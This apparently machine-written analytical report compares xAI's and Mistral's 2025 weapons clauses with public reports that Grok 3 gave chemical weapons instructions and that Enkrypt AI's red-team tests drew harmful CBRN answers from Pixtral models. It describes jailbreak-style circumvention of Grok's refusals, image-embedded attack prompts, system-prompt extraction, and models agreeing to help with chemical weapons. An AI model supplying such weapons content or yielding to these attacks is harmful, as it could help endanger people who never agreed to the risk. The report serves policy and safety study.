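# Weapons clauses at xAI and Mistral after public reports of chemical and biological outputs

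## What a weapons clause is, and what both companies' clauses said in early 2025

A weapons clause is the part of an AI company's usage policy, the rules for public use of its models, that forbids people to develop weapons with the service. The American company xAI, which calls its rules an acceptable use policy, and the French company Mistral AI both had weapons clauses in force in the first half of 2025, when outsiders published reports of hazardous answers from their models. In February, users reported that xAI's Grok 3 had given detailed instructions for chemical weapons. In May, the security firm Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models produced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content far more often than rival models did. The CBRN label covers both the weapons and hazardous material about them.

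Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 14 February 2025, gives the company's purpose as speeding up scientific discovery and describes Grok as a conversational AI that runs on xAI's large language models. xAI was then separate from X Corp., the owner of the social network X, although X offered its users a version of Grok. Mistral AI dates its founding to April 2023. Its main products in early 2025 were Le Chat, a chat assistant since renamed Vibe, and La Plateforme, through which developers build Mistral's models into their own software. Mistral also releases some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the company's control. Mistral's Pixtral models take images as well as text.

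### A rule for users

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the usage policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. A developer makes such a policy binding by writing it into its terms of service or a model's licence. Users then agree to follow the policy, and the developer gains the right to penalise those who break it, for instance by limiting their number of requests or closing their accounts.

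Only seven of the 30 developers, including Mistral, named weapons, while 26 named misinformation. All 30 prohibited unlawful content, which would cover most work on a chemical or biological weapon. Klyman's paper mentions xAI only in a list of developers that had released a model without a usage policy. xAI had published the parameters of an early model, Grok-1, under a standard open-source licence that restricts no uses. Mistral is on the same list for its model Mixtral-8x7B, which shows that a company can have a weapons clause for its own service and none for a model it gives away.

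In a usage policy, the user makes a promise to the company. Someone who works on a nerve agent with Grok's help breaks that promise, but xAI does not breach the policy when Grok gives a dangerous answer, because xAI promised nothing there about Grok's answers. The surrounding contracts also limit the companies' responsibility. xAI supplies its service "as is", warns that output may be incorrect or offensive, and requires users to cover its costs if their use of an output leads to a legal claim. Mistral's terms make users solely responsible for what they do with outputs and guarantee little beyond a service that broadly matches its documentation. Klyman sees usage policies as a means of moving responsibility, and liability, from the developer to the user. A court or regulator might still hold a company responsible for a dangerous answer, but it would need grounds other than the weapons clause.

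So a report of a dangerous output does not by itself show that anyone broke the clause. The clause is also distinct from what the company wants its model to do, what the model does, and what the company does about users who break the rules.

Klyman calls a company's rules for the model itself a "model behavior policy". The company enforces those rules with safeguards, which are technical measures that stop or limit harmful output. Training can teach a model to decline a request, which is called a refusal. A separate program, called an input filter, can check the request and block it before the model answers, and a similar program can check the answer before the user sees it. A model behavior policy often covers more than the rules for users. Klyman notes, for example, that many developers train their models to be polite, but none of them forbids users to generate something rude.

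Red-teaming is the usual way to find out whether a model's safeguards work. Testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output and observe what it produces. The results don't show whether the company has ever closed an account, and a model can do badly even if the company has a strict policy and an active enforcement team.

Enforcement is the hardest of these to see from outside. Klyman reported in an earlier version of the study, a web post from April 2024 under the same title, that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any reason when they enforced them. Social media companies, by contrast, regularly publish counts of what they take down. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse much as a social network does, but strict enforcement is close to impossible once people run the model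 on their own machines.

### xAI's policy of 2 January 2025

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 2 January 2025. It is short and rather informal: users may do as they see fit so long as they are "a good human", obey the law, harm nobody and respect the guardrails. The weapons clause is in the part on harm to people and property. Users may not use the service or its outputs to "Develop bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". The neighbouring entries forbid them to critically harm human life, to destroy property and to take unauthorised actions on behalf of others. xAI introduces the whole list with the phrase "things like", so the entries are examples and an unlisted kind of harm could also count.

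The clause's meaning depends mostly on the verb "develop". xAI forbids a project that the user is carrying out or attempting. The ban extends to outputs, so a person who copies an answer from Grok and later uses it in a laboratory for such a project is in breach. But the clause does not forbid asking about chemical weapons or having Grok write about them. Someone who asked for dangerous instructions out of curiosity, and got them, would not obviously have developed anything.

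xAI's clause names biological and chemical weapons. It covers radiological and nuclear weapons only through the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which the policy does not define but which ordinarily includes them. The clause does not cover rifles or conventional bombs, but building one to hurt somebody would fall under the ban on critically harming human life.

A separate rule bars users from circumventing safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or "otherwise have our official blessing". xAI does not explain in the policy how a tester obtains either status. The rule applies only when there is a safeguard to circumvent. Tricking Grok into dropping a refusal clearly breaks the rule, but asking a direct question and receiving a direct answer does not. A person could therefore obtain hazardous instructions from Grok this way and tell xAI about it without breaking either this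 rule or the weapons clause.

The exception has some value for outside researchers, but little until xAI grants it. Klyman cites a survey by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for research, and warns that the threat of losing an account discourages people from testing models at all. xAI at least acknowledged in writing that some people may have good reasons to attack its safeguards, though it kept the power to decide who they are.

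Every usage policy also needs a scope clause, which sets out the products, users and places of deployment it covers. xAI's covers "anyone using our Service, including consumers, developers and businesses", and refers to the terms of service for the definition of "Service". The consumer terms of February 2025 contain their own list of forbidden activities, which does not include weapons. A single sentence in those terms binds consumers to the weapons clause by requiring them to comply with the usage policy.

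In the same terms, xAI states that the version of Grok on the X platform "is not covered by these Terms" and that people who use it must also agree to X's terms. xAI's documents don't make clear whether the January policy applied to those users. If "Service" means what the consumer terms cover, the policy did not apply to them, and X's own rules governed instead.

xAI warned that it could act against a violator's account, "up to suspension or termination". The consumer terms went further and let xAI close an account without notice, at its sole discretion, if it judged that a person's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. It could therefore remove a user whose questions looked alarming without deciding whether that user had developed a weapon. The terms also allowed automated systems to analyse conversations for safety, and a limited number of staff to read them when investigating misuse.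 The usage policy mentions reporting suspected child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for it, but no reports to outside bodies about weapons or anything else.

### The draft framework and its "heightened safeguards"

The January policy does not cover how Grok should respond to a request about weapons. xAI addressed that in its draft *Risk Management Framework*, whose file name dates it to February 2025. A risk framework is a company's published account of the dangers it tests for, the thresholds it sets and the safeguards it uses.

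xAI accepted in the draft that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to developing CBRN weapons. It promised that Grok would apply "heightened safeguards" to requests that carry a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence, of terrorism, or of the use, development or spread of weapons of mass destruction. One of its examples is a request for step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence. xAI set its main focus on events that would kill more than a hundred people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

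The draft's test is how risky a request is, whoever sends it, whereas the weapons clause in the usage policy depends on what the user is trying to do. Grok could therefore properly refuse a question that no rule forbids users to ask.

xAI did not define "heightened safeguards". It listed measures that it "may potentially utilize". One was refusal training. Another was the circuit breaker, a technique that interrupts the patterns inside a model that lead to hazardous output. The list also had input and output filters, to check the exchange when someone asks Grok about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. xAI added that internal and outside red teams would attack the safeguards, and that it might pay bounties to people who found weaknesses.

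Two exceptions allowed Grok to answer dangerous requests. It could answer vetted, highly trusted users such as safety auditors, and it could answer anyone when the information was "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". The second exception rests on the idea of uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. Refusing to give information that a search engine also returns protects nobody. But a model can also collect scattered facts, put them in order and correct the reader's mistakes, which may help much more than any of the facts alone. xAI did not explain whether it would judge the availability of each fact or of the assembled answer, and that choice could easily decide a dispute about a real output.

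xAI proposed measuring the danger by setting ceilings on test scores, and wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" Grok stays within them. The ceilings in the draft were placeholders. For a test of practical virology, the draft gives "X%", with 15% as an example, and lists scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025. For a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the example ceiling is 65%, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had scored 82.2%. Existing models already exceeded the example ceilings, so the scheme makes most sense if xAI meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, because refusals would lower its scores.

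All six tests in that table concern biology or computer security. One of the question sets that xAI described also has a section on chemical security, but xAI proposed no ceiling for it. In the draft, xAI promised heightened safeguards for chemical weapons requests but gave no number to check them against. Users reported getting chemical weapons instructions from Grok 3 that same month.

xAI also limited which models the draft would govern. It expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", and announced that "Grok" in the text would mean those future systems. Grok 3 was therefore outside it. The definition has an odd effect on one sentence, in which xAI states in the present tense that it trains Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. Whoever wrote that probably had existing practice in mind. Read with the definition, it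 describes the training of models that xAI had not begun to build. The draft is good evidence of what xAI wanted people to expect from its later models, and poor evidence of which safeguards Grok 3 had.

xAI kept some freedom even for later models. It wrote that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. It also left the final choice of benchmarks and thresholds to a later version, which it planned to publish within three months.

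### Mistral's policy of February 2025

Mistral's rules come from a longer and more formal document, Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), a 27-page contract in French that took effect on 6 February 2025. The usage policy fills the last four pages, and customers may use the services only if they follow it. Mistral kept the weapons passage in a later English version, Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which provides the company's own translation.

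Mistral's weapons clause is under the heading "Illegal activities". Mistral first forbids users to engage in, encourage or solicit anything illegal, then gives examples of what they must not generate. These include drug trafficking, content related to "activities with high-risk of physical harm", and the exploitation of people. Mistral's examples of the high-risk activities are weapons development, the military and warfare, and operating critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water.

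The clause does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers them because they are weapons. A nerve agent, a hunting rifle and the management of a waterworks all fall under the same entry, and the text does not rank them by severity.

Mistral's clause is far broader than xAI's in another respect. It forbids users to generate any content "related to" a dangerous activity. A user who asks for weapon instructions out of curiosity therefore breaks Mistral's clause as soon as the model provides them, but arguably does not break xAI's.

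The breadth of the clause depends on whether its heading limits the list to illegal activity. If it does, content about lawful soldiering is fine, but two of Mistral's entries, running a power station and serving in an army, make little sense because both are lawful. If the list stands on its own, Mistral has barred its customers from generating anything related to the military. SpaceWar reported in May 2026 that Mistral had active contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. Either that business does not fit the second reading, or private contracts override the public rules, as Klyman suspects of AI developers generally.

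Mistral's policy lists the company's principles just above the prohibitions. The first is neutrality ("we believe technology should be as neutral as possible"), and the second is to minimise abuse while trusting users to choose controls that suit their needs. These principles are the closest the policy comes to stating an aim for how the models behave, and they include no promise that a model will refuse anything.

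Mistral AI's *Le Chat* (2024), the post that announced the assistant, shows the same attitude. Mistral wrote that it wanted its models to be as useful and "as little opinionated as possible", and described an adjustable moderation mechanism that warns users when a conversation drifts towards sensitive content, a milder response than refusing. Under the 2025 terms, Mistral provides output filters for some services, and customers who choose to turn them off are solely responsible for the output. Mistral's stated neutrality does not cancel the weapons clause, but it means the company forbids weapons content while letting customers control some of the means of preventing it. The terms have no counterpart to xAI's "heightened safeguards".

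Mistral's scope clause takes in all services accessible on its platform, "such as" Le Chat and La Plateforme, together with all users, all content and all activity on those services. The repeated "all" sounds complete, but the platform is the limit. The clause does not mention copies of open-weight models that people run themselves, or Mistral models that customers rent from another company's cloud. For the cloud there was a separate contract, Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for cloud usage. As it stood in October 2024, it excluded Mistral's ordinary platform terms and forbade illicit or unlawful purposes in general, without a word about weapons. Mistral added that it had no access to the cloud customer's systems, so it could hardly have watched for a breach. (By November 2025 it had written both exclusions, for cloud and for open models, into the usage policy.)

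Mistral's terms restrict testers more than xAI's do. They forbid users to interfere with or bypass the security and moderation mechanisms, and they also forbid vulnerability tests, penetration tests and anything similar. They make no exception for red teams, even approved ones. Read literally, the terms bar researchers from looking for hazardous outputs, although users also agree to notify Mistral of any content that violates the usage policy and to let it use their reports to stop its services from producing more of the same.

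Mistral could temporarily suspend or permanently close the account of a user who broke the policy and, where appropriate, report the user to the authorities. It reserved the right to use automated moderation on both Le Chat and La Plateforme. Paying customers of La Plateforme could, for a legitimate reason, ask Mistral to keep their data only as long as it took to produce an answer. Where Mistral agreed, it would have had little data to examine if someone later alleged a breach.

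### The date on Mistral's policy

The usage policy in the French contract is marked "Version en vigueur au 6 février 2024". The other five parts, from the general terms to the special terms for Le Chat, are marked 6 February 2025, a year later, and Mistral's legal team sealed the file electronically on 8 February 2025.

The year 2024 is almost certainly a misprint. The policy names Le Chat as one of the services it covers, but Mistral AI released Le Chat on 26 February 2024, twenty days after the printed date. Klyman's table of usage policies, last updated on 18 April 2024, lists Mistral's restrictions under its terms of use and its Le Chat terms, with no separate usage policy. The cloud contract of October 2024 lists Mistral's other agreements and also includes no usage policy, though this is weaker evidence because the list may not have been complete. Nothing supports the alternative explanation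 that Mistral had a policy in early 2024, revised it to include Le Chat and forgot to change the date.

Mistral had some restriction on weapons before this document, because Klyman counted it among the seven developers that named weapons in April 2024. The clause predates the May 2025 Pixtral report whichever year is correct.

### One harmless question under both texts

Suppose a student writing an essay asks Grok and Le Chat how the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, sorts the substances it controls into lists. The treaty is public, and diplomats, customs officers and chemistry teachers need this information.

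The student does not break xAI's policy, because reading about a treaty is not developing a weapon and no other rule in the policy prohibits it. But xAI does not say where study ends and development begins. The same long series of questions about controlled substances could be for a thesis or for the early planning of a weapon, and the clause depends on that purpose, which xAI can only guess. Under the draft framework, Grok should answer the student's question, since it carries no foreseeable risk and an internet search would answer it. However, xAI proposed to apply its filters to questions about weapons of mass destruction, and a crude filter might block this one.

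Read literally, Mistral's clause forbids the student to generate an account of how a treaty classifies chemical weapons, because the account is content related to weapons and warfare. The same reading would forbid most essays on the First World War. However, the heading "Illegal activities" suggests a narrower reading that permits the essay, since nothing about it is illegal, and the principle of neutrality also favours an answer. It is hard to believe that Mistral intended to forbid such an essay.

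Mistral also forbids users to provide professional advice without proper qualification, and gives "interpretations of the law" as an example. This rule should not apply to the student, who is asking for an explanation and not advising anyone. It might apply if the student passed the answer on to a chemical company as legal guidance.

Neither clause determines whether the model will reply. If Le Chat answered the student's question, Mistral would not have broken its clause, but on a literal reading the student would have. If Grok refused, it would be because of its training or a filter, and xAI's clause would still have allowed the student to ask.

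If the user is again merely curious but asks for working instructions instead of an essay, Mistral's clause works better than xAI's. Its broad wording, which was awkward for the essay, plainly covers the user's conduct. xAI's clause gave a sensible result for the essay, but here it leaves room to argue that the user has not developed anything.

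## February 2025: Grok 3 and the chemical weapons instructions

Around 24 February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's launch, Linus Ekenstam wrote on X that Grok was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" on making chemical weapons of mass destruction. He wanted xAI to stop Grok from answering, and gave no sign of wanting a weapon himself. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Ekenstam co-founded Flocurve, which makes software for finding sales leads, and calls himself an "AI evangelist". VentureBeat mentions no training in chemistry.

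### From the launch to the fix

Elon Musk had presented Grok 3 to the public by 18 February, calling it "kind of a beta" and telling users to expect some imperfections at first, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). xAI's announcement of 19 February, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), described the release as an early preview of a model that was still in training and would change quickly with users' feedback. X's Premium and Premium+ subscribers could use Grok 3 immediately on X and Grok.com, and xAI was extending it to all Grok users with usage limits. Developers had to wait some weeks longer for access, so the people who complained in February were almost certainly using a consumer product.

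xAI published scores for mathematics, science and programming with the announcement, but no safety results. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, complained that there was still no model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's tests and limits. On safety, he wrote, "we are totally in the dark".

Grok had drawn similar complaints before. According to the online newspaper Daily Dot, some X users pointed out in January that it would explain how to make explosives at home, with links to a shop. On the weekend of 22-23 February, a user called ClarkMcDo posted about a conversation with Grok that had moved from illegal drugs to chemical weapons, including one that Grok made up and named. The user wrote that the Grok team was ignoring messages and that the only option left was to make the subject trend.

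Ekenstam's posts came next, including one dated 24 February in which he said that Grok had also produced plans for assassinating Musk and other well-known people. Daily Dot reproduces that post but gives no date for the one about chemical weapons. In a video, Ekenstam said that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI to get it to take some things down or "just turn it off", at least for a while.

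xAI then acted. Ekenstam wrote in an update, which VentureBeat reports, that the company had added guardrails. He thought that the new "triggers" seemed to be working at first, though people could still get around some of them. Werner, in *Elon's Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…*, a jokey retelling on a site for programmers, adds that Ekenstam found xAI "very responsive" and the information "a lot harder" to get out. This sits oddly beside the complaints about unanswered messages, but both can be true if xAI replied only once the posts had spread. Neither VentureBeat nor Werner dates the first reply or says who at xAI sent it.

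xAI changed something within about a day of Ekenstam's posts, unless VentureBeat's editors added his update after publishing their article. The article dates screenshots about another Grok controversy to "yesterday", and *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) was already covering that controversy on the morning of 24 February. VentureBeat therefore published by the 25th at the latest.

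The evidence that Grok began to refuse is thin and consists mainly of Ekenstam's repeat attempts. Werner also wrote that Grok 3 had stopped sharing the instructions, but described no test. Nobody published a set of questions, a number of attempts or a refusal rate from before and after the change. Ekenstam's updates support only the claim that some requests that had worked on Grok no longer did.

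### What outsiders could check

Ekenstam also said he had a full list of suppliers, instructions for getting the materials and a shopping list for laboratory equipment, all for a compound that could "kill millions of people". Werner describes the public evidence for this as a redacted screenshot in which Grok gave ingredients and steps for an undisclosed toxin.

Ekenstam was right to redact the text, because publishing it in full would have spread the material he was complaining about. But the redaction also meant that readers couldn't tell which substance Grok had described or whether the chemistry was correct. Neither VentureBeat nor Daily Dot reports that a chemist examined the output, or that anyone checked whether the suppliers existed and sold the materials.

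Other users saw similar behaviour. ClarkMcDo independently reported chemical weapons content and linked to the conversation. Daily Dot also mentions a researcher who easily tricked Grok into describing incendiary weapons, and users who got information about 3D-printed firearms. Mowshowitz wrote that Grok would instruct people on almost anything it knew about "on the slightest provocation", and mentioned an example involving nuclear weapons. These reports make it very likely that Grok 3 would answer dangerous requests. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the answers, because none of these people is reported to have had an answer checked.

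Later press coverage added little. *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists four French-language articles about the weapons output from 28 February to 4 March, by which time xAI had probably made its fix. The entry's summaries of these articles describe no new test. The AI system that wrote the summaries classed the case as an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred. It named no victim or attempted attack, and seems to have counted the appearance of the instructions as the harm.

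Neither VentureBeat nor Daily Dot says which version or mode of Grok 3 Ekenstam used. xAI offered a standard mode, a "Think" mode that reasons for longer before answering, and DeepSearch, which searches the internet and writes up what it finds. X's Premium+ subscribers had access to Think and DeepSearch at launch. The mode matters for the dispute about open sources. If Ekenstam used DeepSearch, much of his text was probably a summary of public web pages, and the supplier list could have come from a live search. If he used the standard mode without a search, Grok wrote from its training data, and the text is more likely to contain invented details. The version also matters for the usage terms, since xAI's consumer terms excluded Grok on X.

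### A fix without a public explanation

Neither VentureBeat nor Daily Dot quotes any statement from xAI about the chemical weapons output. Everything publicly known about the company's response comes from Ekenstam.

xAI was not silent that week. Users had found a line in Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered on X, blaming a recent hire from OpenAI who had made the change without asking. Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly, though he did not accept the excuse. So xAI gave a public account of a politically embarrassing instruction, with a cause and a person responsible, and apparently gave none of how its model came to hand out weapons instructions.

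The draft risk framework that xAI had just published includes an emergency plan. xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, it would take steps to stop it, which might include notifying the police, cutting off the accounts involved and reviewing afterwards what had gone wrong. It would temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Ekenstam was asking for roughly this kind of shutdown. xAI could reasonably answer that a worried user with a screenshot is not an imminent threat, and that the plan was for future models anyway. But a review would have been useful even without a threat, and the coverage does not mention one.

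### What xAI may have changed

xAI could repair Grok 3 overnight because the model ran on its own computers. Mowshowitz makes this point in the company's favour: the developer of a closed model can patch it after release or, in a real emergency, withdraw it. xAI did not withdraw Grok 3. That leaves three likely kinds of patch, which differ in speed and in how well they hold.

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt. A company can add an instruction to decline questions about weapons, which takes effect in new conversations almost immediately. The model's abilities and habits stay the same, so a user who rephrases the request or argues with the model may still get an answer. xAI used this method for a different problem in the same week. On 21 February, Mowshowitz noticed a line in the prompt that had not been there the day before. Judging by a partial copy from 24 February on the software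 site pyvideotrans, the line was an instruction that Grok, as an AI, may not choose who deserves to die. It blocked one embarrassing question then circulating online, but failed when users varied the question slightly.

The part of the 24 February prompt that pyvideotrans shows contains no similar line about weapons. Neither do two longer copies that users extracted in the spring, one from 27 April by phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt*, and another from 4 May, in *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025). These copies do not rule one out, because xAI may have added a line after the first copy and removed it before the later ones. The instruction about who deserves to die is missing from both spring copies, which suggests that xAI did remove such patches once they were no longer needed. xAI began to publish Grok's prompts only in May, after an unauthorised change to the version on X, according to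 Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. xAI probably did not add a lasting instruction about weapons in February, but the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that it apparently added instructions against misuse to the prompt in late August 2025.

An input filter takes somewhat more work, but because it is separate from the model, the company can install or adjust it without retraining. A hastily built filter tends to catch requests that use obvious terms and miss indirect ones. This fits Ekenstam's description fairly well, since he mentioned "triggers" that worked at first and ways around some of them. xAI had also listed filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction among its possible safeguards. But Ekenstam could see only Grok's replies, and a new refusal looks much the same to a user whether a filter, a prompt or the model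 itself produced it. He also may not have meant "triggers" as a technical term.

Further training is the most fundamental change, since it alters how the model itself responds. It also takes the longest, because the company has to prepare examples of requests and refusals, train on them and check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. One day is very little time for that, but xAI was training Grok 3 continuously and had promised frequent updates, so it might have had a more cautious version ready and released it early.

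A filter seems slightly more likely than the other two. xAI might also have combined methods, such as a crude filter on the first day and better refusal training in the following weeks. Ekenstam's updates show only that it became harder to get these instructions from Grok, and that some people still could.

### Did xAI release Grok 3 without basic refusals?

Mowshowitz called Grok 3 trivial to trick, which implies that it had some refusals but that users could get past them almost immediately. His account is probably more accurate than that of early users who, Daily Dot reported, thought Grok lacked "any real guardrails". Critics could argue that xAI released a powerful model to the public without the most basic protection. The coverage doesn't make clear whether Ekenstam met a refusal at all.

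The argument gains force from what xAI had just written. It had said in the draft framework that it intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before making it generally available. It also planned to test models for dangerous knowledge before public deployment, and suggested reserving some functions for trusted parties. In the Grok 3 announcement xAI even mentioned the framework, as something it had released the week before. (The file of the draft is dated 20 February, a day after the announcement, so xAI may have replaced an earlier copy.)

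xAI has a good reply on the letter of the text. The document was a draft for models whose development had not begun, and Grok 3 was already on sale. Nobody can hold a company to have broken a promise that excluded the product in question. xAI had also warned users that Grok 3 was an unfinished beta and that feedback would shape it, and when the feedback came it acted within a day or so. Some companies take much longer to fix a reported fault.

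That reply refutes the charge that xAI broke its framework, but it is less convincing against the complaint that the release was careless. "Beta" is a fair warning about wrong answers or a clumsy interface, which mostly affect the user, but a chemical attack would injure people who had never agreed to try a beta. The quick repair also counts somewhat against xAI, because if the company could make the instructions much harder to obtain in about a day, it could presumably have done so before the launch. The danger was also foreseeable, since xAI's usage policy had listed chemical weapons since early January.

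xAI later presented this way of working as a strength. In the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI wrote that it watches how the public uses Grok on X and responds rapidly when risks appear, and that this speeds up its discovery of problems. Public use does expose faults that a small team would miss. For weapons it is a poor substitute for testing before release, because the first person to find the fault may keep quiet about it. Mowshowitz hoped that nobody had used the short window in February to do real damage, and none of the coverage reports that anyone did.

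### Would the instructions have helped anyone?

Even if everything above is accurate, Grok 3 may not have made an attack more likely, because its hundreds of pages of instructions could be wrong throughout. A reader's comment on *Grok Grok* gives an example of an unreliable answer from the same days. Isaac Saul, an X user, asked Grok to assess Musk's last thousand posts and reported its firm conclusions, but according to the commenter, Grok's activity log showed that it had consulted only unrelated articles and none of the posts. The chemical weapon that Grok invented for ClarkMcDo deserves similar suspicion, because a language model can easily make up a name and a recipe whether or not the weapon would work.

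xAI's scores from the launch are mixed on this point. Grok 3 answered 75.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without its reasoning mode, and 84.6% with it at the highest setting. On a test of short factual questions it scored only 43.6%, close to the best of the rival models in xAI's table. A model with this profile can explain chemistry well and still get a particular quantity or supplier wrong. Neither test measures whether somebody could follow its instructions in a laboratory.

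A reader without training would struggle to notice such errors. Even specialists found it hard in one of the tests that xAI considered for its draft framework. The test uses biological laboratory procedures, each altered to include a single mistake that would make it fail, along with harmless changes. The average expert scored 38.4% at identifying the mistake. Chemistry is a different subject, but the result suggests that Ekenstam's impression of a long and detailed text should not be treated as evidence that it was accurate. A chemist's opinion would have been worth far more, though even a chemist might have missed something.

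Without an expert check, the accuracy of Ekenstam's text is unknown, but that is no reason to assume it was poor. Even partly wrong instructions could save time for a person who wants a weapon, since that person can correct mistakes, ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with other sources.

The sceptic's other argument is that the information was already public. Mowshowitz saw people respond to the news by saying it "was going to proliferate anyway". xAI's draft framework made an exception for public information. If Grok only repeated what a determined person could read elsewhere, it provided little uplift.

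In the December version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI itself accepts that models without safeguards could "help automate knowledge compilation" and so help people past obstacles to developing weapons. Ekenstam described such a compilation, with materials, equipment, suppliers and steps in one place. Nobody checked whether it was any good.

Specialists disagreed in much the same way about a later version of Grok, after an investigation by the British broadcaster LBC. One, quoted in RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, thought such answers widened the pool of potential users. Another, in Henrys's LBC article of the same title, stressed that the knowledge had long been in open literature and that AI does not supply the practical capability.

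Measuring uplift in Ekenstam's case would have required comparing what a person could plan with Grok 3 to what a similar person could plan with a search engine and a library. Nobody reported making that comparison before xAI changed the model. The February reports are good evidence that Grok 3's refusals were inadequate, but they do not measure its uplift for chemical weapons.

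## May 2025: Enkrypt AI's tests of Mistral's Pixtral models

On 8 May 2025, about ten weeks after the complaints about Grok 3, the American security company Enkrypt AI published its tests of two Mistral models, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B. The evidence against Grok had been one user's redacted screenshot and scattered reports from others, whereas Enkrypt used a fixed set of 200 CBRN prompts and two rival models for comparison. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) reported that 90% of the CBRN prompts drew harmful answers. That figure is much better supported than the more widely repeated claim that Mistral's models were 18 to 40 times more likely than the rivals to produce such content.

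Enkrypt also ran 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation, which drew most of the headlines. They matter here only because one of Enkrypt's totals combines both sets of prompts and Mistral's public reply addressed only child safety.

### What images add

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, and answers in text. Usually, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model processes together with the numbers that represent words. A user can therefore ask about a chart or a scanned contract. AWS's product documentation page *Pixtral Large* lists 124 billion parameters for the larger Pixtral model and gives visual reasoning and document understanding as its uses.

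A harmful request can also reach a model through a picture. Developers teach refusal largely with written examples, and a model that has learned to decline a typed question may not decline when part of the meaning comes from a picture. An input filter that checks only typed words misses the picture. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) blamed the harmful answers on instructions inside image files rather than malicious text.

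Enkrypt's published results cannot show that. Isolating the effect of the pictures would require putting the same 200 questions to the models as plain text, and Enkrypt reports no such control. Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, did make that comparison, though not for CBRN. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) describes 726 adversarial prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half used a picture, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. The text-only prompts worked slightly better overall, and also on Pixtral-12B.

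Appen later tested newer models with the same prompts. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports that in this round Pixtral-Large gave harmful answers to 60% of the text-only prompts and 50% of those with pictures. Pixtral-12B did so more often with pictures (72%) than with text alone (63%), which conflicts with the earlier Appen paper's results for that model. The models probably refused too little in either form, and neither paper supports the idea that Pixtral refused typed requests reliably and failed only on images.

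### How Enkrypt ran the test

Enkrypt tested Pixtral-Large (version 25.02) through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that rents out models from several developers. It tested Pixtral-12B on Mistral's own platform, so different usage terms applied to each model.

Enkrypt compared the Pixtral models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and an Anthropic model, almost certainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The report's text and the press release both name Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a chart caption names "claude-3-sonnet", an older model. The caption's error is probably clerical, since it also has "gpt-4.0" instead of GPT-4o. National Law Review's *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* prints the caption's sentence with the newer Claude model in it. Enkrypt does not state how it accessed either rival model, or whether each model had the same number of tries at every prompt.

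Enkrypt wrote the 200 CBRN prompts to resemble realistic attempts to find information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, then turned them into pairs of text and image. It lists their subjects as chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science. A few pages later it describes the CBRN test as covering "Chemistry, Biology, and Cybersecurity", which looks like text left over from another product's report. If that description were accurate, some of the 200 prompts would have had nothing to do with CBRN weapons. Enkrypt gives no results by subject in the text, so the 90% could combine very different results for, say, chemical and nuclear questions.

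People reviewed the answers in what Enkrypt calls a human-in-the-loop process, a term that usually means software does part of the sorting and people check it. The evaluators assessed each answer's quality, relevance and "potential policy violations". An attack succeeded if the answer was "sensitive or unsafe".

That standard is wide enough that a correct paragraph from an encyclopaedia might count as sensitive without helping anyone build a weapon. Enkrypt doesn't name the policy its evaluators applied. Mistral's February 2025 policy, which forbade users to generate any content related to weapons, would have been about as wide, but nothing indicates that Enkrypt used it. Enkrypt also doesn't say how many evaluators there were, what training they had in chemistry or biology, or how often they agreed. It is unclear whether they knew which model had written an answer, whereas the raters at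 Appen did not know.

The report contains one CBRN example, a question about a chemical weapon and each Pixtral model's answer. Both models begin by agreeing to help, and Enkrypt has blacked out most of what follows. As with Ekenstam's screenshot of Grok, readers can see that the models complied but cannot judge the chemistry.

### Reconciling 68%, 90%, 18 times and 40 times

Enkrypt's basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of red-team prompts that drew a response judged harmful. If 180 of 200 prompts draw responses judged harmful, the rate is 90%.

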